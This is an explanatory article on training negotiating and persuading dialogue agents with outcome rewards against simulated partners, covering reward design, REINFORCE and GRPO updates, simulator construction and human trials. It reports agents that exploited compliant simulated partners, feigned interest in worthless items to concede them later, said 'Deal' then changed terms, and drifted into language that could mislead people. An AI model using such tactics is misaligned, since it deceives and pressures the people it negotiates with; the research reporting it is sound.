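# Training negotiating and persuading dialogue agents on final outcomes against simulated partners

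## What does it mean to train a negotiating or persuading agent on the final outcome?

A negotiating or persuading dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language to change what its partner agrees to, decides or does. The survey *Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these agents from booking assistants and companion chatbots because the agent and its partner may have different or even opposite goals. Developers usually begin by training the agent to continue recorded human conversations as a person would. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored higher. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of reinforcement learning in negotiation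 dialogue to 2005. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) brought it to neural networks that learn wording and strategy together from raw text.

In the simplest form of the method, the agent receives a single number, called an outcome reward, when the conversation ends. It measures only the result, such as points in a deal, a price, an acceptance, or a donation. The other party is usually also a program, called a simulated partner, because training takes thousands of conversations and people are slow and expensive to hire.

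### Three tasks and their scores

In the item-division task of Lewis and colleagues, two parties divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the items, drawn at random so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each party and they cannot both get everything they want. They chat, and then each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. Both get 0 if the entries differ or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

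Suppose an agent and its partner are dividing one book, three hats and one ball. The agent values the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5, while the partner values the book at 10 and the rest at nothing. The agent takes two hats and the ball and scores 7. The partner takes the book and the remaining hat and scores 10. The agent could have taken that hat too, scoring 8 without lowering the partner's score. A deal is Pareto optimal when neither side can gain unless the other loses, so this deal is not Pareto optimal. The agent's outcome reward is still 7, because it counts only the agent's own score.

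In haggling over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a reservation price, a limit known only to that side: the most the buyer will pay ($b$) or the least the seller will accept ($s$). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measures success by surplus share, the part of the gap between the two limits that one side captures. At an agreed price $p$, the buyer's share is $(b-p)/(b-s)$ and the seller's is $(p-s)/(b-s)$. If a buyer with a limit of 50 and a seller with a limit of 30 agree on 35, the buyer captures 15 of the 20 available, a share of 0.75, and the seller's share is 0.25. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, no price suits both, and the sensible result is a walkaway, a negotiation that ends without a deal. No price suited both sides in about 35 per cent of the scenarios that Bergemann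 and colleagues generated.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, score a price differently. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which hired workers haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target. The buyer's utility is 1 at the target, the seller's is 1 at the listing price, and both are 0 halfway between. In one dialogue, a television listed at 275 dollars, with a buyer's target of 192, sold for 225. The midpoint is 233.50, so the buyer's utility is about 0.2 and the seller's about −0.2.

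The third task is persuasion. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired crowdworkers and asked one to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Afterwards the persuadee privately chose an amount to give, up to the full payment. Across 1,017 dialogues, 54 per cent of persuadees gave something. The amount can serve as the outcome reward, or, if the request allows only yes or no, the reward can be 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. According to Wang and colleagues, negotiators seek an agreement between two sides, whereas a persuader tries to change one person's attitude and decision. The persuadee therefore has no score, and the task does not measure whether giving was a good decision for them.

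People may also agree to donate during the chat and then give nothing. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, account for this in the reward. At every turn, their persuader receives a weighted sum of agreement (0.4) and amount donated (0.4), minus a penalty for changes of mind (0.2). Small networks estimate each quantity. A reward like this, given during the dialogue for progress towards the result, is called a process reward.

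Zhan and colleagues classify item division as integrative negotiation, where several issues leave room for trades that help both sides. They classify price and donation as distributive, where the parties divide a fixed amount. Real contracts mix the two. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, train seller agents on contracts of seven to ten terms, some distributive and others integrative.

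Designers must also choose a score for walking away without a deal. Lewis et al. score it 0. He et al. score it −1, which for a buyer is as bad as paying the full listing price. Tabacof and Joglekar score it −0.3, on a scale where the seller's worst possible contract scores 0 and the best scores 1. This choice affects which demands an agent ought to learn to make. Suppose a firm demand scores 0.9 if the partner accepts it and ends in a walkaway otherwise, while a soft demand is always accepted and scores 0.5. If a walkaway scores 0, the firm demand has the higher average score when partners accept it more than about 56 per cent of the time. If a walkaway scores −0.3, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent. On Tabacof and Joglekar's scale, even the worst contract scores higher than a walkaway, so a seller trained on it has no reason to leave.

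A computer must also be able to determine the result from the conversation. Bergemann and colleagues note that a price mentioned in free chat may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their agents therefore make and answer offers through formal commands, alongside ordinary messages. In Tabacof and Joglekar's setup, each turn ends with a coded counteroffer or acceptance, and a running ledger records the terms named so far.

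### The training loop

Lewis and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. They first trained a network on 5,808 human dialogues to predict the next word, given one side's values and the conversation so far. The resulting imitation model talks roughly as the people in the data did and has not yet been trained on any reward.

They then made two copies of it, a learner and a frozen copy that played its partner. Training a model against a copy of itself, whether the copy is frozen or also learning, is called self-play. The two negotiated over a pool of items, each drawing its words at random from its own predicted probabilities. At the end, both stated the division, and the learner received its points. After each dialogue, an update made the words the learner had used more probable if its score was better than usual and less probable if it was worse. The run took 4,086 dialogues.

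Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because, when both copies learned, the pair drifted away from human language. This is not surprising, since a reward in points does not penalize departures from English. Even with the partner frozen, they added one round of plain imitation after every four reward updates to keep the learner's language from drifting.

The training loop is much the same with large language models. Bergemann and colleagues begin by imitating model-written dialogues, then train against a fixed commercial model. Tabacof and Joglekar skip the imitation stage and use instruction-following versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. Their buyers are also fixed models, GPT-5.5 in a fifth of the scenarios and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in the rest. Each update uses 128 conversations and trains the seller only on its own words, with the buyer's words as context.

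### From one number to an update

A negotiation may run to fifty words or several hundred, and the reward is a single number. Some rule has to spread it over the words. Lewis and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from 1992. It gives the word at position $t$ the credit

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the learner's final score, $\mu$ the running average of its scores so far, $T$ the length of the dialogue and $\gamma$ a discount, which they set at 0.95. The update then moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

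$$\sum_t R(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

summed over the learner's own words, with $g$ standing for the items and their values. In plain terms, each word becomes more probable in proportion to its credit, or less probable if the credit is negative.

If the learner scores 7 when its average is 5.5, the last word gets a credit of 1.5, a word twenty places earlier gets 0.54, and one fifty places earlier gets 0.12. The average dialogue in the human data is about fifty words long, so the opening request gets very little credit. The discount assumes that later words matter more. That assumption looks doubtful for haggling, since research on anchoring, which Bergemann et al. review, has found that the opening offer predicts the final price. He et al. used the same kind of update without the discount, so every word in a dialogue gets equal credit.

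Both of the 2026 language-model studies of negotiation use a newer rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model produces a group of $G$ attempts from the same starting point, here $G$ conversations over the same goods with the same private values. Each attempt's reward is then compared with the others:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

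This advantage is the same for every word $t$ of attempt $i$. Four conversations that score 8, 7, 5 and 0 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so their advantages are roughly 1.0, 0.6, 0 and −1.6. The full rule also limits how far one update can shift a word's probability and penalises drift from the starting model. This penalty serves much the same purpose as the interleaved imitation of 2017.

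Bergemann and colleagues chose GRPO because negotiation results depend heavily on the scenario. A score of 5 is poor when the pool would have allowed 9 but respectable when both sides want the same ball, and a running average over all scenarios doesn't separate the two cases. However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to groups with little variation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Three scores of 7 and one of 8 produce the same advantages as three walkaways at 0 and one 8, though the gap is a single point in the first group and the difference between a deal and no deal in the second. If all the conversations in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. A reward is called sparse when it arrives so seldom, or differs so seldom between attempts, that it gives the agent little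 to learn from.

### Why imitation was not enough

Agents are trained on the final outcome because people often negotiate badly, so an agent that copies them well can negotiate badly too. In the data of Lewis and colleagues, 76.9 per cent of agreed deals were Pareto optimal, so in nearly one deal in four, one side could have scored more without the other scoring less. Chawla and colleagues conclude in their survey that supervised learning from people's dialogues is "fundamentally insufficient" because average people often play such tasks badly. Zhan and colleagues give some of the reasons: people without training do not know which strategies to use, fail to ask what the other side wants because they treat the exchange as a contest, and are too optimistic about how things will go.

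Imitation also biases a model towards accepting offers. Lewis et al. noticed that there are fewer ways to agree than to make a counteroffer. The model's probability for countering is split among many wordings, while its probability for accepting is concentrated in a few, so a model that picks probable replies tends to accept. He et al. saw the same bias in their word-level imitation model, which closed deals quickly because phrases like "I can do that" are common in the data.

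Bergemann and colleagues argue that modern language models, though trained on far more text than a few thousand crowdworker chats, start with a related handicap because their training favours fluency and agreeableness. Such models accept deals that lose them money and fail to leave when no good deal exists. One could train only on the best dialogues available, and Bergemann and colleagues do filter theirs, but reinforcement learning could also produce strategies that nobody in the data used.

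### The doubt about objective rewards

Chawla and colleagues also doubted that promise. They did not think that reinforcement learning on objective rewards alone would dependably teach an agent the harder skills of influencing people, particularly if those rewards measure only part of what good negotiation or persuasion requires. This was a judgement about the field in 2022, when the agents were small, and they did not base it on an experiment of their own. They wanted an agent to be judged on its language and on how the partner feels about it afterwards, as well as on the outcome. They remark that a buyer has arguably failed if the seller ends up hating them, however good the price.

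A short dialogue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows three weaknesses of training an agent on the final outcome against a simulated partner: the reward is narrow, it comes too late, and the partner does not behave like a person. The agent and its partner were dividing two books, a hat and three balls. The agent, trained on its own score, valued each book at 1, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. Its partner, a frozen imitation model, valued the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book, and the partner offered the balls and one book. The agent then asked for the balls and the hat, and the partner agreed, which gave the agent 8 points and the partner 0.

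The agent received its reward of 8 only after the conversation ended, and that reward applied to every turn. The partner's offer was already worth 7 to the agent, so the second demand earned one extra point, yet the update also rewards the opening line and the closing formality. *DeepSeekMath* raises the same problem for long mathematical solutions, where a reward only at the end may be too little to learn from efficiently, and also tries rewards after each step. Tabacof and Joglekar choose not to reward each turn in negotiation. Doing so would require a judge or a rule of thumb about concessions, and either would build in the strategy the agent is supposed to discover.

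The reward also did not count the partner's points. If the agent had left the hat to its partner and taken both books instead, it would still have scored 8, and the partner would have scored 7. Because training used only the agent's points, both deals would have earned the same reward.

A person in the partner's position, with a hat worth 7 at stake, would have had nothing to lose by refusing, because the deal and a walkaway were both worth 0. The imitation model accepted the deal because it had learned from dialogues of which about 80 per cent end in agreement. He et al. acknowledge the same problem with their own simulated partner, which often gives in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed.

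More practice should ease the first of these problems, because over enough conversations, words that helped will appear in good deals more often than words that didn't. It does not help with a narrow reward or a compliant partner. An agent that trains longer against the partner in this dialogue will still be rewarded for demanding the hat.

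## How are simulated partners built?

An agent can learn that a demand was too greedy only if its partner refuses it, so the partner's design determines much of what the agent learns. Researchers faced this problem well before anyone trained negotiating agents on raw text. In the 1990s they wanted telephone booking systems to learn by trial and error when to ask a question, when to confirm an answer and when to let the caller lead. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* that there were far too few recorded calls for this, and that the best strategy might not appear in them. A simulated caller could hold any number of conversations and respond when the system tried something new.

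### Callers with goals and agendas

The earliest statistical simulators chose the caller's next move from the system's last move alone, using probabilities estimated from recorded calls. The caller's answers could therefore each fit the question but make no sense together. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues, a caller flying from New York also gives New York as the destination. Later simulators gave the caller a goal that stayed the same for the whole call.

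*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes the agenda-based simulator, which combines a goal with hand-written rules. Each conversation starts from a random goal that the booking system cannot see, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre and getting its telephone number. The simulator turns the goal into a stack of things to tell the system and things to ask it, then works from the top. If the system asks about price, a rule puts "cheap" on top of the stack, so the simulator gives that answer before continuing with the rest.

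A caller like this is consistent and takes little compute to run, and a booking system can learn from it what to ask and in what order. However, the system cannot learn to handle behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes the approach as infeasible for complex tasks without an explicit agenda, and haggling is arguably one of them. A seller wants a high price but has no list of facts to get through, and the seller's next move depends on the buyer's arguments and patience.

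Fixed goals suit persuasion even less, because the persuader is trying to change what the other side wants. Schatzmann and colleagues called fixed goals simplistic even for flight bookings, where a caller may give up a window seat if a much cheaper aisle seat turns up. A designer can write a rule for when the simulated partner changes its mind, but the agent then learns to satisfy that rule, whether or not people decide that way.

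An agent can also adapt too closely to one simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues describe tests in which strategies learned with a crude simulator did well against that simulator but failed against better ones. Most research groups at the time would not have noticed this problem, because they tested each strategy on the same simulator they had used to train it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of this kind of training.

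In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on recorded conversations to play the caller in full sentences. Booking systems trained against it did better than those trained against an agenda-based caller, in tests across the two simulators and with real users.

### A frozen imitation model

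Lewis and colleagues brought the same idea to negotiation with a frozen partner, and Chawla and colleagues still used their set-up in 2023. The partner is built from recorded dialogues, without rules, and writes like the people in them. An agent can learn from it which requests people tend to grant and how to word an offer to get an answer.

The weakness of an imitation model is that it is trained only on replies to things people actually said. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in the item-division task. Its agents exchanged dialogue acts, short codes for moves such as proposing a division, insisting or agreeing, instead of sentences. As the learner explored, it made moves that were rare or absent in the partner's data, and the partner did not respond to them sensibly. For example, the partner did not punish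 a learner for repeating an unfair proposal, so the learners ended up making the same demand over and over.

Mixing imitation updates into training, as Lewis and colleagues did, keeps the learner closer to the data. But Kwon and colleagues found that if the data contain few disagreements, the learner becomes too willing to compromise.

Their own solution was to keep teaching the partner, with new examples instead of a reward. They gave each practice negotiation a novelty score,

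$$s = \min_t \log p_{\text{partner}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the learner's move at step $t$ and $p_{\text{partner}}$ is the probability that the partner's model gives to that move. If the partner's model gave a learner's three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, the score is $\log 0.01$, or about −4.6. The most surprising negotiations went to an expert, who took over the partner's side and played on to the end. Kwon and colleagues then retrained the partner on the expert's replies, so that it could refuse or leave the next time the learner badgered it.

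The trained agents got better deals for themselves, and their deals were more often Pareto optimal, against both simulated and human partners. However, the "expert" that stood in for a person was another imitation model, trained on better dialogues, so the partner could learn to resist badgering only as well as that model did.

### Why the partner usually does not learn too

The partner can also learn from its own reward, so that it stops accepting bad deals. But training both sides made the agents of Lewis and colleagues diverge from human language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) use the term "language drift" for this gradual loss of the original language's grammar and meanings in agents trained only to complete a task.

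Freezing the partner gives the learner a reason to keep using ordinary language. Suppose the learner writes "balls balls hat" where a person would write "I'd like two balls and the hat", and its partner understands. The deal earns the same points as it would have with a proper sentence. If both sides are learning, their updates make this exchange more likely, and the pair can develop more shorthand from it. A frozen partner that learned from English would misread the phrase more often, and the learner would lose points.

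*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) finds that the most severe form of language drift is pragmatic drift, in which a speaker and a listener who learn together settle on uses of words that a person would not share. This can be harder to notice than bad grammar, because the sentences may look normal and still mislead a human partner. *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (2021) lists preventing a "secret language" among the main challenges of training two bots from scratch.

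Freezing the partner reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Lewis and colleagues found that their model's perplexity on human messages, where lower means better prediction, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training, even with a frozen partner and regular imitation updates. They point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the English got worse, since the agent may just be producing different messages.

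He and colleagues addressed language drift by separating strategy from wording. In their system, the reward changes only which dialogue act the agent picks, such as a counteroffer of 225 dollars, and a second component retrieves a matching sentence written by a person. Lu and colleagues still let training change the agent's wording. They repeatedly copied the agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift in a toy signalling game and a translation game, but they did not try it on negotiation.

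The second reason for freezing the partner is stability. Reinforcement learning is easier when the same action keeps leading to the same results. Suppose the learner discovers that opening with a demand for every ball earns 8 points on average. If the partner then learns to refuse, the same opening may earn 3, and the earlier updates will have reinforced an opening that now works poorly. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trained both sides at once, calls this setting non-stationary. Kwon and colleagues say that earlier work froze the partner to keep training stable.

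Joint training can still work. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a booking system and its simulated user together on requests for hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Both began as imitation models, and together they completed 58.0 per cent of the test tasks. Training both with rewards at every turn, such as for asking for missing details and avoiding repetition, raised the rate to 73.0 per cent. Training only the system with the same rewards, while the user stayed frozen, raised it to 70.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from training the system. When the models were rewarded only for completing the task, with a small penalty for length, joint training added less than one point.

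Fourteen assessors compared dialogues from before and after the reward training, and in 70.5 per cent of comparisons they judged the later simulated user more like a real person.

This experiment probably succeeded for two reasons. Like He and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues applied the reward to the choice of dialogue acts, whose meanings people had fixed in advance. The two sides also wanted the same result, so an improvement in one helped the other.

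A simulated seller would learn to give in if it shared the buyer's reward. If it were rewarded for its own profit, it would learn to bargain hard, but not necessarily realistically. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) offers some evidence on this from language models playing a version of the item-division game. Self-play made their dialogues less varied and did not appear to teach them negotiation tactics.

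### A language model in the role

Large language models let researchers write a partner's instructions in plain English. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), one model sells a balloon to another. The seller always opens at 20 dollars and the buyer at 10. Between rounds, a third model gives one player three suggestions for getting a better price. The other player is always the same version of GPT-3.5. Later studies of reward training use partners of this kind, with fixed commercial models as buyers and sellers.

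A prompted model can respond fluently to moves that no crowdworker made, which removes much of the problem that Kwon and colleagues found. But its reactions come from its general training. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), such simulators tend to agree even with the agent's mistakes and to stay in their assigned character more consistently than a person would. An agent trained on reward can exploit both tendencies. Zeng and colleagues add that the simulated person can change character during a conversation and that small changes to the prompt can alter its behaviour. To limit this, they put an agenda in the persuadee's prompt, an idea borrowed from the older simulators.

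*EAU* (2026) mixes the two types of simulator. With probability $\epsilon$ the simulated user follows explicit rules, and otherwise a language model plays the user. A supervising agent can revise the rules, the language model's instructions and $\epsilon$ during training. The partner can therefore adapt as the learner improves without optimizing a reward of its own.

Equations can also constrain how a prompted model reasons. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) builds persuadees from a model with two weights, one on new evidence and one on prior beliefs. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, then hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. With both weights at 1, as in Bayes' rule, the juror's odds of guilt become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If the weight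 on evidence is 0.5, the odds become $\sqrt{3}$ to 1, or about 63 per cent.

The study fitted these numbers to verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, covering 56,623 cases. Models prompted with the fitted numbers matched the real verdicts better than models prompted with a description of a character. The study also trained persuaders, and those that practised on listeners with a mixture of reasoning styles changed beliefs more in held-out cases than those that practised only on Bayesian listeners. This is a good reason to use varied partners, although weighing evidence is only one part of being persuaded.

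### A persuadee bound by psychological rules

PERSUARENA, the simulator in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026), gives a frozen language model a hidden psychological profile and a fixed procedure for reaching a decision. The profile covers the persuadee's motives, its trust in the persuader and one of four types of resistance. The persuader sees none of this and has to find it out by talking. Liu, Shen and colleagues argued that persuadees without this structure are either unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily stubborn.

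| Type of resistance | Why the persuadee resists | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | It is certain of its view | Evidence |
| Identity threat | The view is part of who it is | A way to change without losing face |
| Autonomy resistance | It dislikes pressure, however good the argument | Leaving it a real choice |
| Ambivalent avoidance | Its own motives conflict | Bringing the conflict into the open and resolving it |

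Resistance is also meant to change during the conversation. Orders and repeated arguments increase it (psychologists call this reactance), and heavy pressure can undo earlier progress. If the persuader uses one strategy more than twice without progress, the persuadee becomes permanently resistant to that strategy. Trust falls more after a bad turn than it rises after a good one. Liu and colleagues take these effects from established psychology, but the exact rules, such as the limit of two uses, are their own.

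After every message from the persuader, the persuadee goes through a list of checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the persuader's last two or more turns brought nothing new, it ends the conversation without a decision.
2. If there is no concrete request yet, it keeps talking.
3. If the request goes against its values, it rejects it.
4. If the request is reasonable, the result depends on its concerns. It accepts if every concern is resolved, and accepts conditionally if all that remains is something it must check outside the conversation, such as a price quote. It rejects if a main concern is still open and the latest message did nothing about it. Otherwise it repeats what is unresolved and keeps talking.
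5. If it needs time to think alone, it ends the conversation without a decision.

The five possible states are acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection, undecided, and closed without a decision. A separate program reads the state and determines what happens next. After a conditional acceptance, the persuader has about two more exchanges to win full acceptance. The persuader can recover from two rejections, but a third ends the conversation. The program also deletes any decision code the persuader writes, so the persuader cannot earn reward by declaring its own success.

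In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer and has used for 15 years. Webb has an entrenched belief and little trust in the officer's goodwill. He is also hiding two complications that arose from the protocol, and he fears a change would reopen the review of them. The officer knows that the accreditation body has objected to the protocol and that the hospital could lose its top trauma rating.

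This is her strongest argument, but Webb's instructions make him resist more at any hint of an administrative motive, so opening with it makes the agent's task harder. If the agent's next two messages only press the point again, the first check ends the conversation. An agent that first asks about his clinical objections can look for evidence that answers them.

An agent can learn from such a persuadee to ask questions before it argues and to change course when an argument fails. If the partner gave in after a few turns of insistence, the agent would learn to keep insisting instead. However, the persuader's prompt already recommends asking first and changing course, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well an agent follows that advice.

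It is also uncertain how reliably the language model follows the rules. It has to apply them by reading the conversation, since no program counts repetitions or stores a level of trust. Ordinary code enforces only the endings. There is some evidence that persuadees in PERSUARENA can become less receptive, as intended. For every persuader that Liu and colleagues evaluated, at least 15 per cent of turns had this effect, judging by the persuadee's answers to hidden yes-or-no questions. Those answers also supply a process reward for training.

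But the same profiles produce different behaviour when different models play them. One trained persuader won full acceptance from 80 per cent of identity-threat persuadees when GPT-5.6 Luna played them, and from 30 per cent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An agent trained against these partners therefore learns about the model playing them as well as the psychology in their profiles. Language models also wrote the scenarios, and Liu and colleagues did not have people check the profiles or talk to the trained agent.

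### Training without a partner

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, tried to train a persuader without a simulated partner. They argued that a persuadee with realistically varied responses is as hard to build as the persuader. Their method, DialGAIL, uses the recorded donation dialogues of Wang and colleagues and has the agent practise only the persuader's lines.

At each of the persuader's turns, the agent writes ten candidate replies. The reply that the human persuader gave earns 10 points, a high value because there is only one such reply among the ten candidates. A repetitive or inconsistent candidate earns −2. A candidate that passes these checks earns 3 if it contains a persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to emotion, and 2 if it does not. Sentences longer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) incur a penalty of 3. Training makes higher-scoring replies more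 probable, while limiting how far the agent can move from its starting model. The conversation then continues with the recorded human reply.

Simple programs check each candidate for repetition and inconsistency. A candidate counts as repetitive if the distinct words it shares with an earlier sentence make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two. "Do you want to donate today" and "Do you want to donate now" share five words out of seven, or 0.71, so the second would count as a repetition. The program makes an exception if, for instance, the persuadee asked to hear the information again. To find inconsistencies, it keeps a short record of facts about each speaker. Thanking someone for a donation they have just refused would contradict that record.

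This reward measures sentence quality and does not depend on the amount donated. The recorded conversation continues the same way whatever the agent writes, so training provides no evidence of how a persuadee would have responded to the agent's words. The agent can learn to be coherent and to use familiar appeals, but not which appeal works on whom.

To select among candidate replies, Shi and colleagues had an expert hold ten conversations with the system and mark which candidates were acceptable, then trained a classifier to imitate those choices. At first they also tried using the classifier's choices as a reward. But the classifier was right 79.4 per cent of the time and tended to favour common sentences, so the agent learned to produce common sentences all the time. After that, they used the classifier only to select replies in live conversations.

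Shi and colleagues then tested each version of the system on 50 people. The original model persuaded 50 per cent to donate, and the average gift was 0.33 dollars. Filtering out bad replies and letting the classifier choose among the rest raised this to 72 per cent and 0.62 dollars. When they added DialGAIL's reward training, people rated the system as more persuasive, 2.98 out of 5 against 2.72, but only 61 per cent donated, and the average gift was 0.53 dollars. With 50 people in each group, the drop may be due to chance. The expert's choices, which took three hours to collect, apparently increased donations, but the experiment provides no evidence that the reward training did.

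## What happened when the first score-trained agents negotiated with people?

In simulation, the first agents trained on an outcome reward got much better deals than the imitation models they started from. Most of that advantage disappeared when Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on people in 2017, because people refused demands that the simulated partner accepted. In 2023, Chawla and colleagues argued that the simulated partner caused the drop, and tested the idea by training agents against a more stubborn one.

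### Planning with imagined conversations

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 human dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios. They kept 252 of these scenarios out of training and used them to test the agents.

The study compared the imitation model with a version that had been trained further, to score more points against a frozen copy of the original. Each model was tested both replying directly and using dialogue rollouts, which made four agents. Dialogue rollouts are a planning method that simulates the rest of the conversation for each candidate reply and picks the best. They need no extra training, because the agent estimates its score during the conversation without changing its network.

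An agent using rollouts first writes ten candidate messages. From each candidate it then continues the conversation to the end five times, writing the lines of both sides. It can do this because imitation training taught the network to predict the partner's words as well as its own. The value of a candidate $u$ is the average

$$R(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\,p(o_s)$$

where $o_s$ is the most likely division at the end of imagined conversation $s$, $r(o_s)$ is the number of points it would give the agent, and $p(o_s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to it. The probability lowers the value of conversations with an unclear ending, since both sides get 0 if they enter different divisions.

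Suppose the partner has offered a division worth 5 points to the agent. If the agent writes "Deal", all five imagined conversations end with those 5 points, each with a probability of 0.95, so the candidate is worth 4.75. If the agent asks for one more hat instead, four conversations end with 8 points and one with 4. The average is 7.2, and with a probability of 0.8 each time, that candidate is worth about 5.8, so the agent asks for the hat. But if half of real partners walked away at the request, it would be worth only about 2.9, and accepting would have been better. The agent cannot learn how often real partners walk away from its imagined conversations, because the partner in them behaves like the imitation model.

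### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested the four agents against the imitation model and against crowdworkers. They told the crowdworkers that their partner was another person. In each pair of scores below, the agent's score comes first, and a conversation without a deal counts as 0.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
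|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation model with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

An agent's average score is the average value of its deals multiplied by the share of conversations that end in a deal. The agent that combined reward training with rollouts averaged 8.8 points per deal with the imitation model and reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations, for an average score of 8.3. With people, its average score fell to 4.6, almost entirely because only 57.2% of conversations ended in a deal. The deals it did reach still averaged 8.0 points.

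Without rollouts, the reward-trained agent got only slightly better deals from people than the imitation model did, averaging 6.4 points per deal against 6.2. The share of its conversations that ended in a deal was nine percentage points lower, and its deals would have had to average about 7 points to make up for the lost ones. Its deals with the simulated partner averaged 7.9 points, so most of the extra points it had learned to extract depended on that partner giving in.

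The people also scored lower against the agent with both reward training and rollouts, averaging 4.2 points compared with 5.8 against the imitation model. The agent's problem was that it reached too few deals. The deals it did reach were efficient, since 82.4 per cent of them were Pareto optimal, compared with 66.2 per cent for the imitation model.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their reward-trained agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with people. This holds only for conversations that ended in a deal. Averaged over all conversations, only the imitation model with rollouts did better than plain imitation. Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, said the best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators". That agent scored slightly more than the people it faced, 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached a deal in 57 per cent of its negotiations,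 compared with 80 per cent when two people negotiated with each other.

The announcement also lists as a strength that the agent keeps negotiating until it succeeds, but this persistence seems to have driven people away. Lewis and colleagues found that their agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. Conversations between people and the agent that used both methods lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. People often chose to leave with 0 points rather than give in.

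Some of the agents' habits made this worse. They would begin a message with "Deal" and then propose different terms, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from the data, where messages that begin with agreement usually come at the end of a negotiation and partners rarely argue with them. The agents also sometimes pretended to want worthless items so that they could concede them later.

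Some conversations failed because the two sides entered different divisions, rather than because someone walked away. Low stakes may also have contributed. When Lewis and colleagues collected their dialogues, they paid workers 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. On terms like these, a worker loses no money by refusing a mediocre deal.

### Mixed results in later tests

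He He and colleagues got a similar but larger drop in 2018. They trained agents on the same item-division task, against a frozen imitation model, but left out both rollouts and the regular imitation updates. Their word-level agent reached a deal with people in 33 per cent of conversations and averaged 2.9 points, compared with 70 per cent and 4.7 points for its imitation model. An agent trained by applying the reward only to the choice of dialogue acts used more natural language, but still reached deals in only 38 per cent of conversations and averaged 3.3 points.

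In price haggling, the word-level agent almost always opened by offering to pick the item up, then named its target price. Three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its messages. People agreed to a deal 31 per cent of the time, and when they did, the agent got its full target price.

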